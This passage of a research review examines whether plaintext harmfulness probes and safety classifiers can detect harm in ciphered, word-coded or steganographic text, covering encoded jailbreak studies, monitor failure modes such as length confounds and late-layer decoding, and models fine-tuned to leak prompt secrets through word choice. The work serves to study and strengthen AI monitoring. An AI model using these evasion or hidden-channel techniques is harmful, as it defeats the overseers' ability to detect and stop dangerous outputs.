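Comparing the model with and without the adapter gives the best evidence so far that a plaintext probe can detect harm in encoded text. Both versions were given the same encoded text, so features of the text, such as its length, cannot alone explain why the AUROC rose from about 0.6 without the adapter to about 0.98 with it. The adapter must have changed the activations so that harmful and benign requests were easier to tell apart. He and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to decode the ciphers. This is the most natural explanation, although they do not report how well the model could turn each cipher back into plaintext.

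It also seems unlikely that the probes merely learned to detect ciphers. He et al. describe encoding the users' requests and mention no exception for benign ones. If they encoded both harmful and benign requests, a probe that gave every encoded request the same high score would have an AUROC of 0.5.

The result also suggests that a model does not need to be very good at a cipher for a probe to work. He and colleagues' probe ranked almost all requests correctly using the activations of an 8-billion-parameter model. Models of that size reasoned poorly in letter ciphers in tests by Kim and Kang and by Youstra and colleagues. Recognizing that a message is about biological weapons probably takes much less skill than reasoning about them. If so, a probe might start to work before the cipher becomes useful to an attacker.

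However, the test was probably easy. The plaintext AUROC of 0.999 matches results on a collection in which the harmful examples come from people trying to extract weapons information and the benign ones are random chats. A probe could do well on that collection by recognizing the topic. On a harder collection, where both the harmful and the benign conversations were about biology, the same probe's log-space AUROC, which emphasizes low false-positive rates, was 0.68 even in plaintext, compared with 0.96 on the easier collection.

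A stricter test would pair harmful and harmless encoded requests on the same subject. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) takes this approach with probes for harmful requests, which its subtitle describes as "risk detectors, not context adjudicators". A probe that recognizes dangerous subjects through a cipher could still be useful as a first stage that passes suspicious requests to a stronger classifier, though that classifier would also have to read the cipher.

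He and colleagues also reported only ordinary AUROC for the ciphers, even though they argue elsewhere in the paper that AUROC can be high when a probe performs poorly at low false-positive rates. So it is unknown how many encoded attacks their probes would catch while flagging only 1% of benign encoded requests.

### Why plaintext training failed in one study and worked in the other

Youstra and colleagues report that a probe trained only on plaintext had "limited ability" to detect harm in new ciphers. Adding one cipher family to the training data greatly improved detection, and each additional family brought a small further improvement. The probes in He and colleagues' study did well on all five ciphers without having been trained on any of them. The experiments differ in many ways that could explain the different results.

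| | Youstra and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Activations | Layer 32 of 80 | All layers together |
| Tokens | Last token only | Whole text, combined in four ways |
| Kind of harm | General harmful requests | Biological weapons |
| Training in the cipher | Included answering harmful requests | Ordinary conversations |
| Measure | Accuracy at a fixed threshold | AUROC |

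The difference in measures could be enough to produce both results. Suppose a plaintext probe with a threshold of 0.5 gives two encoded harmful messages scores of 0.30 and 0.40, and two encoded benign messages scores of 0.05 and 0.10. Both harmful messages score higher than both benign ones, so the AUROC, which He and colleagues use, is 1.0. But no score reaches 0.5, so the accuracy on harmful messages, which Youstra and colleagues use, is zero.

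In this example, the probe has learned the right direction, but its scores are too low. The four probabilities correspond to scores of about −0.85, −0.41, −2.94 and −2.20 before the sigmoid function. If the provider added 1.5 to the constant b in the probe's formula and left the weights unchanged, the probabilities would become 0.66, 0.75, 0.19 and 0.33. The threshold of 0.5 would then separate the messages perfectly.

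*Minionese* (2026) reports a similar pattern in natural languages. In three models, a linear probe could still detect harmfulness in all but the languages with the least training data, but the models' own refusal signal was often too weak to trigger a refusal. The refusal threshold is inside the model, whereas a provider sets a probe's threshold, but in both cases the information is present and the signal falls below a cutoff that was set for other text.

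A shift in scores would also explain why adding one cipher family helped so much. The encoded examples could have taught the probe to raise its scores for encoded text. Youstra and colleagues suggest, more optimistically, that the probe learned to recognize harm regardless of the cipher. Or it may have learned to treat encoding as a sign of harm, because every encoded example in its training data was harmful. All three would produce a large jump in accuracy after the first family and good results on new ones, so accuracy can't be used to distinguish them. The plaintext-only probe's AUROC on harmful and benign messages in the same cipher could be, since a high AUROC would mean that the problem was the threshold.

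Differences in the training data may also matter. He and colleagues say their biology probes were trained on attacks that scatter a harmful request through other text or disguise the answer. The training data included none of the five ciphers, but it did include disguised harm, so calling these plaintext probes is slightly generous. The probes also targeted a narrower kind of harm. A probe for biological weapons may need to detect only a few distinctive concepts, while one for harmful requests in general has to cover everything from fraud to violence.

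Youstra and colleagues' focus on the last token could also have made transfer harder. At the end of a request, the model is about to begin its response, so its activations may reflect whether it will refuse as well as what the request says. A plaintext probe that had partly learned to detect upcoming refusals would miss harmful encoded requests that the model was about to answer, and Youstra and colleagues had trained their cipher models to answer such requests. He and colleagues, by contrast, read the whole text and trained their adapters on ordinary conversations. Neither study tested this explanation.

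He and colleagues may also have an advantage because they read all the layers, and the useful signal may move to a different layer when the text is in cipher. Model size is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Larger models handle ciphers better, so transfer should have been easier on the larger model, but that is where plaintext training failed.

A provider that wants to use a plaintext probe on ciphers would still need to check the probe's threshold on encoded text, using both benign and harmful examples. With only harmful examples, the provider could lower the threshold until the probe caught all of them and not notice that it also flagged every benign encoded message.

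### Encoded requests, not encoded answers

Neither study shows a probe detecting harm while a model writes encoded text. He and colleagues encoded the users' requests, so the model was reading the cipher. Their adapters were trained on both encoded requests and encoded answers, so the model could probably have answered in the cipher, but they did not report probe scores for such answers. The test texts seem to have contained no plaintext answers either, because the probes could have detected harmful ones without an adapter, and the scores without an adapter were low.

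The CIFR experiments are slightly more ambiguous. Youstra and colleagues define their probe as reading the last token of the input, and they test it on encoded harmful prompts. But they also mention collecting activations for "each prompt (and completion)", so some of the vectors may come from the end of an answer. Those vectors would show what the model represents after processing the whole text, but not whether a probe could have raised an alarm halfway through the answer.

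This gap may not matter much for the attack that Youstra and colleagues considered, because the attacker asks the question in cipher and a probe that recognizes the request can stop the answer before it starts. The gap is more serious when the request looks harmless and only the encoded answer is harmful, or when a model hides its reasoning in a code without being asked.

The probes from He and colleagues could score an encoded answer token by token without redesign. A researcher would need to have the adapted model answer harmful and harmless questions in a cipher, decode the answers to label them, and run the probe only on the answer tokens. Attention would still carry information from the request into those tokens, so the test should also include harmful requests that the model refuses in cipher. A probe that flagged those refusals would be detecting the harmful request rather than a harmful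 answer.

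## How a probe can seem to read a code the model cannot

A probe trained to detect harmful requests can learn any difference between its harmful and harmless examples, and harmfulness is rarely the only one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, showed this with ordinary, unencoded English. They trained probes to tell harmful requests from ordinary instructions, and the probes were right more than 98% of the time on new examples from the same collections. They then had GPT-4o make the harmful requests innocent while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama 3.1 8B still flagged 79% of the innocent versions of requests from one collection. After GPT-4o rephrased those versions, the probe flagged only 4%. The probe had apparently learned the phrasing of the requests in that collection rather than what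 makes them harmful.

Topic can also skew a probe's results. *The Entanglement Wall* reports that five probes with an AUROC of at least 0.996 on a broad test dropped to between 0.70 and 0.86 on 70 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one harmless request on the same topic. At their original thresholds, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. Probes trained on matched pairs could distinguish harmful from harmless requests in all three models tested, so the activations did contain the distinction.

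A code hides the words of a message but leaves other differences between messages in place. For example, a cipher that replaces each letter with another preserves a message's length and its pattern of repeated letters. If the harmful messages in a test happen to be longer than the benign ones, a probe can separate the two groups even if the model has not decoded any of the words.

### Testing a probe on random labels

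Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check how much of a probe's success is its own doing. They trained probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, using the activations of ELMo, an early language model. As a control task, they gave every distinct word a random label, so that "dog" might always count as a verb and "ran" as an adjective. ELMo has no reason to represent such labels, so a probe can only get them right by memorizing which word has which label. The probe's selectivity is the difference between the two results:

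selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A small neural network labeled 97.3% of words correctly on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, which uses random labels, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, for a selectivity of 26 points. The linear probe's success is therefore much better evidence about ELMo, but its score on the random labels shows that even a linear probe can memorize a lot.

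Accounting for selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify the word more easily from the first layer and use it as a shortcut.

Control tasks don't fit harmfulness well. Belinkov notes in his review of probing that they suit properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Memorizing the label of a word like "dog" helps a probe because the word appears many times in a collection, but most prompts appear only once. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* adds that the control task may be too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label.

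Testing a probe on different texts from those it was trained on creates another difficulty. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) argues that random labels are not the only possible control in this case, and also compares its probes with random directions in the activations. A probe trained on random labels may be too weak a baseline for a transferred probe. Zhang and colleagues found that such a probe gives nearly the same score to everything, so its AUROC stays very close to 0.5 and almost any real probe looks good by comparison. They therefore designed other controls for encoded text.

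### Nineteen codes and two safety classifiers

Zhang and colleagues studied two safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, which read encoded prompts and write only a verdict. The results therefore don't show what happens inside a model that writes encoded text, but the same errors could affect a probe on such a model.

When an encoded attack gets past a guard, the guard may have failed to detect the harmful content, or it may have detected it and still output "safe". To distinguish these cases, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe on each guard's activations for 100 harmful and 100 benign plaintext prompts on matching topics. They then applied the probe, without retraining, to the same prompts in 19 codes. Twelve were ciphers or number codes, two reordered words or letters, and five disguised the letters without replacing the message, for instance by putting invisible characters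 between them.

The researchers recorded activations at two tokens and 32 layers, 64 places in all, and kept the place with the highest AUROC. Picking the highest inflates the result by itself. With 100 prompts in each group, if the 64 readings were independent and random, the best would typically have an AUROC of about 0.6. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the labels of the encoded prompts 200 times and found the best of the 64 AUROCs each time. A code passed if its real AUROC was higher than nearly all of these 200 shuffled results.

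On this ordinary permutation test alone, the probe seemed to detect harmful content in 17 of the 19 codes for Llama Guard and 12 for WildGuard, including many ciphers that the guards almost never blocked. Three further checks ruled out most of these codes.

| Check, added to those above it | Codes accepted for Llama Guard | Of these, codes its base model cannot decode | Codes accepted for WildGuard | Of these, codes its base model cannot decode |
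|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permutation test | 17 | at least 10 | 12 | at least 7 |
| Matching for length | 6 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Floor from undecodable codes | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Held-out prompts | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The columns on undecodable codes provide a partly independent check. A guard cannot write out a decoded message, so Zhang and colleagues tested decoding on the general-purpose model behind it, called its base model. Llama 3.1 8B failed every time on 12 of the codes, and Mistral 7B on 14. If the guards are no better at decoding than their base models, a probe that seems to find harm in these codes must be detecting something else.

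### Length, undecodable codes and familiar prompts

The harmful prompts averaged 86 characters and the benign ones 74. Ranking the prompts by length alone gives an AUROC of 0.654, and every code preserves this difference to some extent. An ordinary permutation test, which shuffles the labels freely, can't detect that a probe is relying on length. Suppose a probe's score is just the number of characters. Three harmful prompts have 90 characters and one has 60, while one benign prompt has 90 and three have 60. The AUROC is 0.75, counting ties as half. Shuffling the labels gives 0.5 on average, so 0.75 looks like a real finding, at least in a larger sample with the same proportions.

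Zhang and colleagues instead shuffled labels only among prompts of similar length. In the example, every shuffle then leaves three of the four long prompts and one of the four short ones labeled "harmful", so the AUROC is always 0.75, the same as the probe's real score. Under this stricter test, the number of accepted codes fell from 17 to 6 for Llama Guard and from 12 to 7 for WildGuard.

A probe may also pick up surface features other than length, such as how often certain characters occur. The next check therefore measures how well the probe does on the undecodable codes, where the guard has presumably decoded nothing. Suppose it reaches AUROCs of 0.60, 0.62, 0.64, 0.66 and 0.68 on five such codes. The average is 0.64, and adding two standard deviations gives a floor of about 0.70. A new code with an AUROC of 0.69 fails even if a permutation test finds the result significant, because the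 probe does nearly as well on codes that nobody expects the guard to read. This check left four codes for each guard.

The table shows zeros for this check by design, because the undecodable codes set the floor and therefore cannot pass it. One of them would have cleared Llama Guard's floor if it had been an ordinary candidate. Zhang and colleagues report that the multiplier of two standard deviations was slightly too low for that guard.

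The last check is for memorization. Zhang and colleagues had tested the probe on new codes, but with the prompts it was trained on. With thousands of activation values per prompt and only 200 prompts, a linear probe can memorize every label, even if the labels have nothing to do with harm. If the guard partly decodes an encoded version of a training prompt, its activations will resemble those for the plaintext, and the probe will return the memorized label. A high score may therefore show that the guard partly decoded the training prompts, but not that the probe would detect harm in a new encoded prompt.

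To remove this advantage, they trained the probe on half of the prompts in plaintext and tested it on encoded versions of the other half, repeating this for 200 random splits. The best AUROC, for look-alike letters in Llama Guard, fell from 0.985 to 0.845. The original figure was also suspicious because a probe tested on unseen plaintext prompts reached only 0.935 at the same layer and token, and a code should not make harm easier to detect.

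Comparing scores with the floor could not have revealed this error, because memory helps only if the guard decodes enough to recognize the prompt. Memory added 0.15 to 0.24 to the AUROC on codes that disguised the letters, but at most 0.05 on the undecodable codes. The floor therefore hardly moved when Zhang and colleagues held out prompts, while the scores above it dropped. Wide letters in Llama Guard had passed every earlier check but now scored 0.706, just below the floor of 0.707. A difference of 0.001 means little, but the same code also scored below a cipher that the base model could not decode at all.

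### The cipher that seemed decoded

That cipher, a Caesar shift, works like ROT-13 but moves the letters by a different number of places. It produced the largest result in Zhang and colleagues' first analysis, and they initially built the study around it. Llama Guard seemed to have decoded 77% of the harmful prompts while blocking none. The result passed the ordinary permutation test and even the length-matched one, in which none of the 200 shuffles did as well.

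But Llama 3.1 8B never decoded this cipher, and the probe's AUROC was only a few thousandths above the range for undecodable codes. Three codes showed the same pattern in WildGuard, with apparent rates of 66% to 76%, though its base model could not decode any of them.

The counting method makes such errors likely. A prompt counts as "decoded but not blocked" if the probe's score is high and the guard labels the prompt "safe". Suppose the probe wrongly gives high scores to 60 of 100 harmful prompts, regardless of the guard's verdict. If the guard blocks 90 of the 100, only about 6 will count as decoded but not blocked. If it blocks none, all 60 will. A faulty probe therefore produces the highest counts on the codes that the guard is least able to read.

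The same caution applies to modest scores in other studies. In the study by He and colleagues, probes had AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.67 on ciphers that the model had not learned, which could suggest that it partly understood them. But length alone gave an AUROC of 0.654 on Zhang and colleagues' prompts, so a probe could score in this range without any decoding. Youstra and colleagues did not test benign encoded messages, so none of these checks can be applied to their near-perfect cipher scores without new data.

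### Unmeasured ciphers

Neither guard blocked more than 2 of 100 harmful prompts in any genuine cipher. Zhang and colleagues call the ciphers "unmeasured" instead of "not decoded" because their probe is linear and reads one token at one layer. The guards might represent the meaning in a form that only a nonlinear probe could extract, or spread it over several tokens.

The floor relies on a similar assumption, that a code is unreadable if the base model can't write out the message. But a guard could detect the topic of a message that its base model can't write out. In that case, the floor would be too high and might exclude codes that the guard can partly read. Zhang and colleagues accept this risk because it can only lead them to claim too little.

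For both guards, the codes that survived are look-alike letters, invisible characters and reversed word order, which all leave most of the message intact. Reversing the word order does not change the words themselves, and Zhang and colleagues treat it as a control. They found clear cases of a guard that represented the harm and still answered "safe" only with invisible characters. These cases made up about 8 of 100 harmful prompts for Llama Guard and 7 for WildGuard, down from 17 and 23 before they held out prompts.

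WildGuard's fourth code, which adds accent-like marks to letters, failed a different check. Each encoded prompt came with a sentence announcing the code, and a guard might react to that sentence alone. To test this, the researchers also attached the sentence to plaintext prompts. WildGuard blocked 44 of 100 benign plaintext prompts with the sentence but only 25 of 100 harmful encoded ones, so its verdicts on this code are little evidence of what it decoded. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) separates format from content similarly and warns that probes meant to detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested may instead respond to the test's layout.

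Zhang and colleagues also looked for the opposite error, in which a guard blocks a prompt just because it looks encoded. On the surviving codes, at most 1 in 100 harmful prompts seemed to be blocked without being decoded. But this figure comes from a lenient threshold and a probe trained on the same prompts. With a stricter threshold and held-out prompts, the count rose to between 7 and 26, so the evidence that the guard avoids this error is weak.

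### A harmful request behind a coded answer

A probe on a model that writes encoded text can also mislead because the user's request is still in the context. Suppose a user asks in plain English for a poison recipe in ROT-13, but the model is bad at ROT-13 and writes gibberish. If the probe gives every token of the answer a high score, a researcher could wrongly conclude that it has detected a coded recipe.

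A probe can seem to read a code the model cannot because attention carries information from the request into the tokens of the answer. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that activations at the last token of a request group mainly by whether the request is harmful. A few tokens later, just before the answer starts, they group mainly by whether the model will refuse. So when the model writes its first coded letter, its activations may already reflect both the harmfulness of the request and whether the model will refuse it.

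Limiting the probe to output tokens doesn't remove the problem. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) presents a probe that stops harmful responses by averaging activations over their first few tokens. It helps against attackers who supply the opening words of the answer. Together with a second defense, it cut the success rate of these attacks from 68% to 8% on a Mistral model and from 53% to zero on a Llama model. But the prompt is still in the context, so the results can't show how much of the signal comes from the answer.

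Experiments with text classifiers suggest that the request could account for a large part of a probe's success. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) used seven models' answers to about 6,000 prompts. Five classifiers were trained on prompts with their answers, then tested with and without the answers. Their scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, where a perfect classifier gets 1 and random guessing gets about 0.04 because so few answers were harmful. Four of the five scored between 0.65 and 0.71 with the answers and still scored between 0.38 and 0.51 without them. The fifth and best classifier relied almost entirely on the answer, and its score fell from 0.885 to 0.05 without it. A probe's reliance on the request could fall anywhere between these cases.

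Whether a probe detects the request or the coded answer is crucial to the scientific question, because a probe that detects only the request provides no evidence that the activations carry the answer's plain meaning. It matters less to a defender, because if a user asks for a poison recipe and the model is writing one, the defender is right to stop it in either case.

A probe that detects harmful requests rather than harmful answers would still give the defender false alarms. In Mishra and colleagues' data, 53% of the prompts had a malicious label, but fewer than 4% of the answers were harmful, mostly because the models responded safely. When the four classifiers saw only the prompt, more than half of the exchanges they flagged were safe. Such a probe would also miss a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request, and an ordinary prompt filter could do the same job.

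Researchers can separate the two signals by pairing each request with different answers. They would have the model write coded answers, swap the requests, and run the model on the new pairs. The model does not need to have written an answer in response to its new request, because the activations at a token depend only on the text up to that point. Every request should name the code so that the model has the same information about it in each pair. The scores below are invented to show what a probe that detects the request would produce.

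| | Harmful coded answer | Harmless coded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Harmless request | 0.2 | 0.1 |

If the probe detected the answer instead, the scores in the first column would be high and those in the second would be low. Both mismatched combinations are needed because a probe might also react to an answer that does not fit its request.

### A test that would settle the matter

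No published study seems to combine all the necessary controls, but the experiment is feasible with an open-weight model. Researchers would first check that the model can use the code, by asking it to decode messages and by decoding what it writes. They should also run the probe on a version of the model that has not learned the code, as He and colleagues did, and on at least a few codes that the model cannot use. Otherwise they won't know what score the probe would get if the model decoded nothing.

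The texts would come in pairs on the same topic, such as a working phishing email and an explanation of how to recognize one. Each would appear in plaintext and in code, introduced by the same sentence. Benign texts in the same format are an important control for probes in general. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar one for malicious instructions hidden in screenshots, with harmless text in a banner of the same color, size and position.

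The members of each pair should be about the same length in both tokens and characters. Zhang and colleagues calculated how much more often a rule based only on length could block harmful prompts than benign ones. For reversed word order in WildGuard, the largest possible gap was 22 percentage points with length measured in characters and 34 with length measured in tokens, so matching length in characters alone would have hidden part of the problem.

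The researchers would train the probe on plaintext from one set of pairs and test it on coded answers from another. *The Entanglement Wall* keeps both members of a pair on the same side of this split, so a threshold chosen on one member is never tested on the other. The researchers would score only the answer's tokens, with the requests exchanged as described above. Besides the AUROC, they should report how many harmful answers the probe catches at a fixed false-positive rate on benign coded answers. This takes more data than most of these studies use, because with 100 benign answers, a false-positive rate of 1% depends on a single text.

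A good probe result would show that the plain meaning is readable from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention, and earlier interventions have had mixed results. Belinkov describes one study in which adjusting activations using a probe improved a model's grammar on difficult sentences, and another in which removing what a probe had found often made little difference. Zhang and colleagues name such an intervention as their next step but have not carried it out.

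Zhao and colleagues offer a useful template for this. To harmless requests, they added a question like "Could this user prompt cause harm?", which the model would normally answer with no. The model tended to answer yes when they pushed its activations along the direction for harmfulness, but still tended to answer no when they pushed them along the direction for refusal. This result distinguishes a change in how the model judges the text from a general tendency to refuse.

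The researchers could have the model write a harmless passage in code, push the activations at the coded tokens along the probe's direction, and ask the model whether the passage could cause harm. They could also remove that direction while the model writes a harmful answer in code, then decode the answer and check whether its content has changed. In both tests, they should compare the effect with that of equally large changes along random directions. If only the probe's direction changes the judgment or the content, the model is probably using what the probe detects.

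## Codes invented by the attacker

Instead of using a well-known cipher, an attacker can define a new code in the prompt, such as a scrambled alphabet or a list of words that stand for other words, and ask the model to answer in it. The code is new to the model, and no provider could have included it in a probe's training data.

How a model learned a code may affect what a probe can read. Models learn ROT-13 in pretraining, which stores the rule in their weights. Fine-tuning on a code does the same. A code defined in the prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so the model has to work out the rule from the context every time.

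| How the model learned the code | Tests on a model reading it | Tests on a model writing it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Plaintext harmfulness probes on two safety classifiers | Logit lens on single words |
| Fine-tuning | Harmfulness probes in two studies | Logit lens and concept vectors on harmless reasoning in ROT-13 |
| Definition or examples in the prompt | A plaintext direction on one cipher | No probe test |

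No published study seems to have run a plaintext probe on a model that was writing in a code defined only in its prompt, so it is unknown whether such a probe would work. The probes that He and colleagues used worked on fine-tuned ciphers, but this result may not carry over. Those probes did poorly until an adapter had taught the model each cipher, and here the model would have to learn the code from the prompt alone.

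### A plaintext direction on a cipher taught in the prompt

The nearest test is in *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), which studies how models get from recognizing a sensitive request to refusing it. In three small open-weight models, Frank used plaintext prompts to find a direction in the activations that separates sensitive prompts from matched harmless ones. A prompt's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. Frank then rewrote 120 sensitive prompts for each model in a letter-substitution cipher, taught the cipher through examples in the prompt, and scored the encoded prompts along the same direction.

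| Model | Subject of the prompts | Plaintext score | Encoded score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Chinese political topics | 142.3 | 48.5 | 66% |
| Phi-4 mini | Harmful requests | 37.1 | 4.3 | 88% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Harmful requests | 97.6 | 28.9 | 70% |

A threshold chosen on plaintext would probably miss most of these encoded prompts, but the drop in score doesn't show that the models failed to decode them. In Qwen, encoding lowered the sensitive prompts' average score by 93.8, about three times the gap of 31.8 between sensitive and harmless prompts. This put them far below the harmless average of 110.5. If Qwen had simply not understood the message, the score would more likely be close to that of harmless text. The prompt's odd format may by itself shift the activations along this direction.

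The harmless prompts in this comparison were apparently in plaintext. If so, the test cannot show whether encoded sensitive prompts still score higher than encoded harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of safety classifiers by comparing each encoded prompt with benign prompts in the same code, so any shift caused by the code affects both groups.

The result also depends on the layer. In Phi, one attention head at layer 13 helps trigger refusals. At that layer, encoded harmful prompts scored about the same as harmless ones, but in layers 24 to 29 they scored higher. Phi may therefore decode the message too late to trigger its refusal mechanism. If so, a probe on a later layer could detect harmful prompts that the model fails to refuse. Frank is more cautious because the later rise might reflect the work of processing a cipher rather than the meaning of the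 message.

Frank also copied that head's activations from the plaintext version of each prompt into Phi's run on the encoded version. An automated check counted 58 refusals in 120 prompts, up from none. So Phi could still refuse many of the encoded prompts when it received the missing signal. Nobody checked these refusals by hand, and a similar test on Qwen produced none, although Qwen refused only 9 of the 120 prompts even in plaintext.

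The experiment covers one main cipher and tests models of at most 8 billion parameters while they read encoded text. Without the copied activations, the models mostly decoded the prompt or treated it as a puzzle. Scores might be quite different for a larger model that learns the cipher well from the prompt.

### Codes that replace whole words

*ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested codes that replace words instead of letters. (This is a different Fang from the one who studied ROT-13 with Marks.) In one of the codes, "apple" might stand for "school" throughout. In one task, the model saw product reviews labeled positive or negative, with many words replaced, and then had to label a new review. The prompt never stated the code, so the model could only infer it.

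For comparison, the researchers replaced the same words with a random substitute each time they appeared, so there was no rule to learn. The difference in accuracy between the two versions measures how much the model benefits from a consistent code. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon reviews, with 60% of the vocabulary replaced. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Examples in the prompt | Random replacement | Consistent code | Difference in points |
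|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.1% | 67.8% | 4.7 |
| 20 | 64.7% | 72.3% | 7.6 |
| 50 | 72.5% | 82.6% | 10.1 |

The model evidently learned something about the code, and learned more with more examples. On two of the other three tasks, however, extra examples soon stopped helping, and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama gained no more from the consistent code than the 8-billion-parameter version. The researchers also made the test easier by choosing examples that contained the replaced words the model would need.

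Fang and colleagues applied the logit lens just before each replaced word and compared how it ranked the original word and the replacement. As examples accumulated, the deeper layers ranked the replacement higher. Random replacement produced no such trend. They take this as a sign that the model was starting to understand the code, though they call the trend weak.

This is less encouraging for a defender than the ROT-13 result, in which the lens showed the plain word in the middle layers, because here the code word gained on the plain word. A model could also produce this trend by learning that "apple" keeps turning up in certain places, without ever connecting it to "school". The random version can't rule this out, because no single replacement recurs in the same role in that version. The lens result is therefore weak evidence that the plain meaning was readable.

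### How a familiar word takes on a new meaning

An attacker who uses ordinary words as code needs the model to at least partly set aside their usual meanings. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how this happens. They gave Llama 3.1 8B long lists of unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand". The order looked random but followed a hidden map. In one version, 16 words sat on a four-by-four grid, and each word in the list was adjacent to the previous one. To continue the list correctly, the model had to treat "apple" as a place on the grid.

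The researchers measured how well the activations matched the map with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ ‖x_i − x_j‖²,

where the sum runs over neighboring words on the map and x_i is the average activation vector for word i. Suppose "apple" and "bird" are neighbors, and their vectors are (0, 0) and (3, 4). The pair adds 25 to the energy. If the vector for "bird" moves to (1, 0), the pair adds only 1. Low energy means that neighbors on the map have similar activations.

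With little context, the activations reflected the words' familiar meanings. Once the list was long enough, their arrangement suddenly changed to match the map. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly, which suggests that the model had to learn the map before it could use it. Copying word pairs from earlier in the list could not explain how accuracy improved.

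The change was greatest in the deeper layers. In a version with words arranged in a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as expected for two fruits. Around layer 26, they were almost at opposite ends, matching their positions in the ring.

Words with strong associations behaved differently. Llama normally represents the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. When Park and colleagues gave the days a new order, the original circle remained in the two directions along which the activations varied most, and the new order appeared only in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model still followed the new order well. A model can therefore act on a new meaning while the old one remains the most prominent in its activations.

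A new representation may also be of limited use to the model. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) repeated the map experiment and found that models usually form the new representations but often cannot use them flexibly. Sometimes the new structure appeared early and then broke down as the list grew.

### What a probe at one layer would read

Suppose a prompt establishes that "bread" means a bomb, and a provider monitors the answer with a probe trained on plaintext. If the model treats "bread" as it treated the words on Park and colleagues' maps, the probe's output would be roughly as follows.

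| Layer | Shortly after the code appears | After many uses of the code |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Bread | Mostly bread |
| Deep | Bread | Bomb, perhaps with bread still prominent |

A probe on an early layer would then score the whole answer as harmless. A probe on a deep layer might score the opening sentences as harmless and later ones as harmful, even if all were equally dangerous. If the system averages scores over time, the alarm would come even later, and the user might already have the important part of the answer.

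The change depends on the amount of context since the code first appeared, not just the length of the answer. A prompt with many worked examples could cause the change before the model writes its first word, in which case a deep probe might work from the beginning. A short definition followed by a short answer would be harder to catch.

Reading all layers at once would not remove the problem. The probe learns its weights from plaintext, where the layers usually represent the same meaning for a word. If the early layers represent bread and the deep layers represent a bomb, the weighted sum could fall on either side of the threshold.

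These predictions could be wrong because the map experiment differs from a word code in two ways. Park and colleagues left the model to infer the map from examples, whereas a prompt that states "bread means bomb" outright might take effect much faster. The more important difference is that their words acquired positions on a map rather than dangerous meanings. A plaintext probe would need the activations for "bread" to move toward those the model has for "bomb", and the map experiment doesn't show whether they would. Researchers could test this by giving a model a word code, having it write a long answer, and plotting a probe's score at every layer as the answer grows.

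### Secrets hidden in ordinary-looking text

Text that carries an invented code may also look ordinary. Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, fine-tuned models to leak a secret from the prompt through fluent text on another subject. If an organization ran such a model on confidential material and published the output, an accomplice with the key could extract the secret.

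In the tests, the secret was four random letters, encoded as 32 bits. A hidden rule split the model's vocabulary into two groups, and each output token's group represented one bit. Most positions in a sentence allow several reasonable words, so the model could usually pick one from the right group and still make sense.

An earlier attack of this kind, TrojanStego, used a rule that outsiders could easily work out. Westphal and colleagues based their rule on the model's own vectors for words and a secret key. This made the text harder to decode without the key and, in most setups, easier for the model to write. With an adapter, Llama 3.1 8B transmitted the whole secret correctly in up to 30% of cases, compared with 17% under the old rule. For Ministral 8B, the figure rose from 24% to 43%. Because a single wrong bit spoils the secret, accuracy was much higher for individual bits. In a later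 round of training that mixed in ordinary instructions, 15 of 16 setups got about 95% to 99% of the bits right.

Westphal and colleagues argue that a defender can't spot such a model by comparing its word choices with those of the original, because all fine-tuning changes a model's word choices. They give an example in which every token carries 10 bits but the shift is very small, at 0.026 nats. The example assumes that the word the code requires is always the model's second choice, with a probability of 30%. But carrying 10 bits per token requires dividing the words into 1,024 groups, and few of these could contain such a likely word, so the real shift would be larger. The argument is more convincing for the single bit per token that they tested.

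The researchers therefore examined the activations. Each model wrote 1,000 responses of 32 tokens, each with a different secret in the prompt. The researchers recorded activations at four evenly spaced layers, trained linear probes on 800 responses and tested them on the other 200. They did the same with the original model, which had the secrets in its prompts but had not been trained to leak them. This comparison is essential because every prompt contained the secret in plaintext, so any model's activations could contain some trace of it.

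The researchers trained one set of probes on the assumption that the defender knows the scheme. A separate probe for each token and layer, 128 in all, predicted whether the token carried a 0 or a 1. In the earlier layers, the probe results were generally similar for the fine-tuned and original models. At the last layer, accuracy reached 95% to 100% for the fine-tuned models, compared with about 60% for the originals, except under the scheme that derived both the letter code and the word groups from the model's vectors. The difference between the fine-tuned and original models was also less clear for Ministral when the researchers had trained all its weights instead of an adapter.

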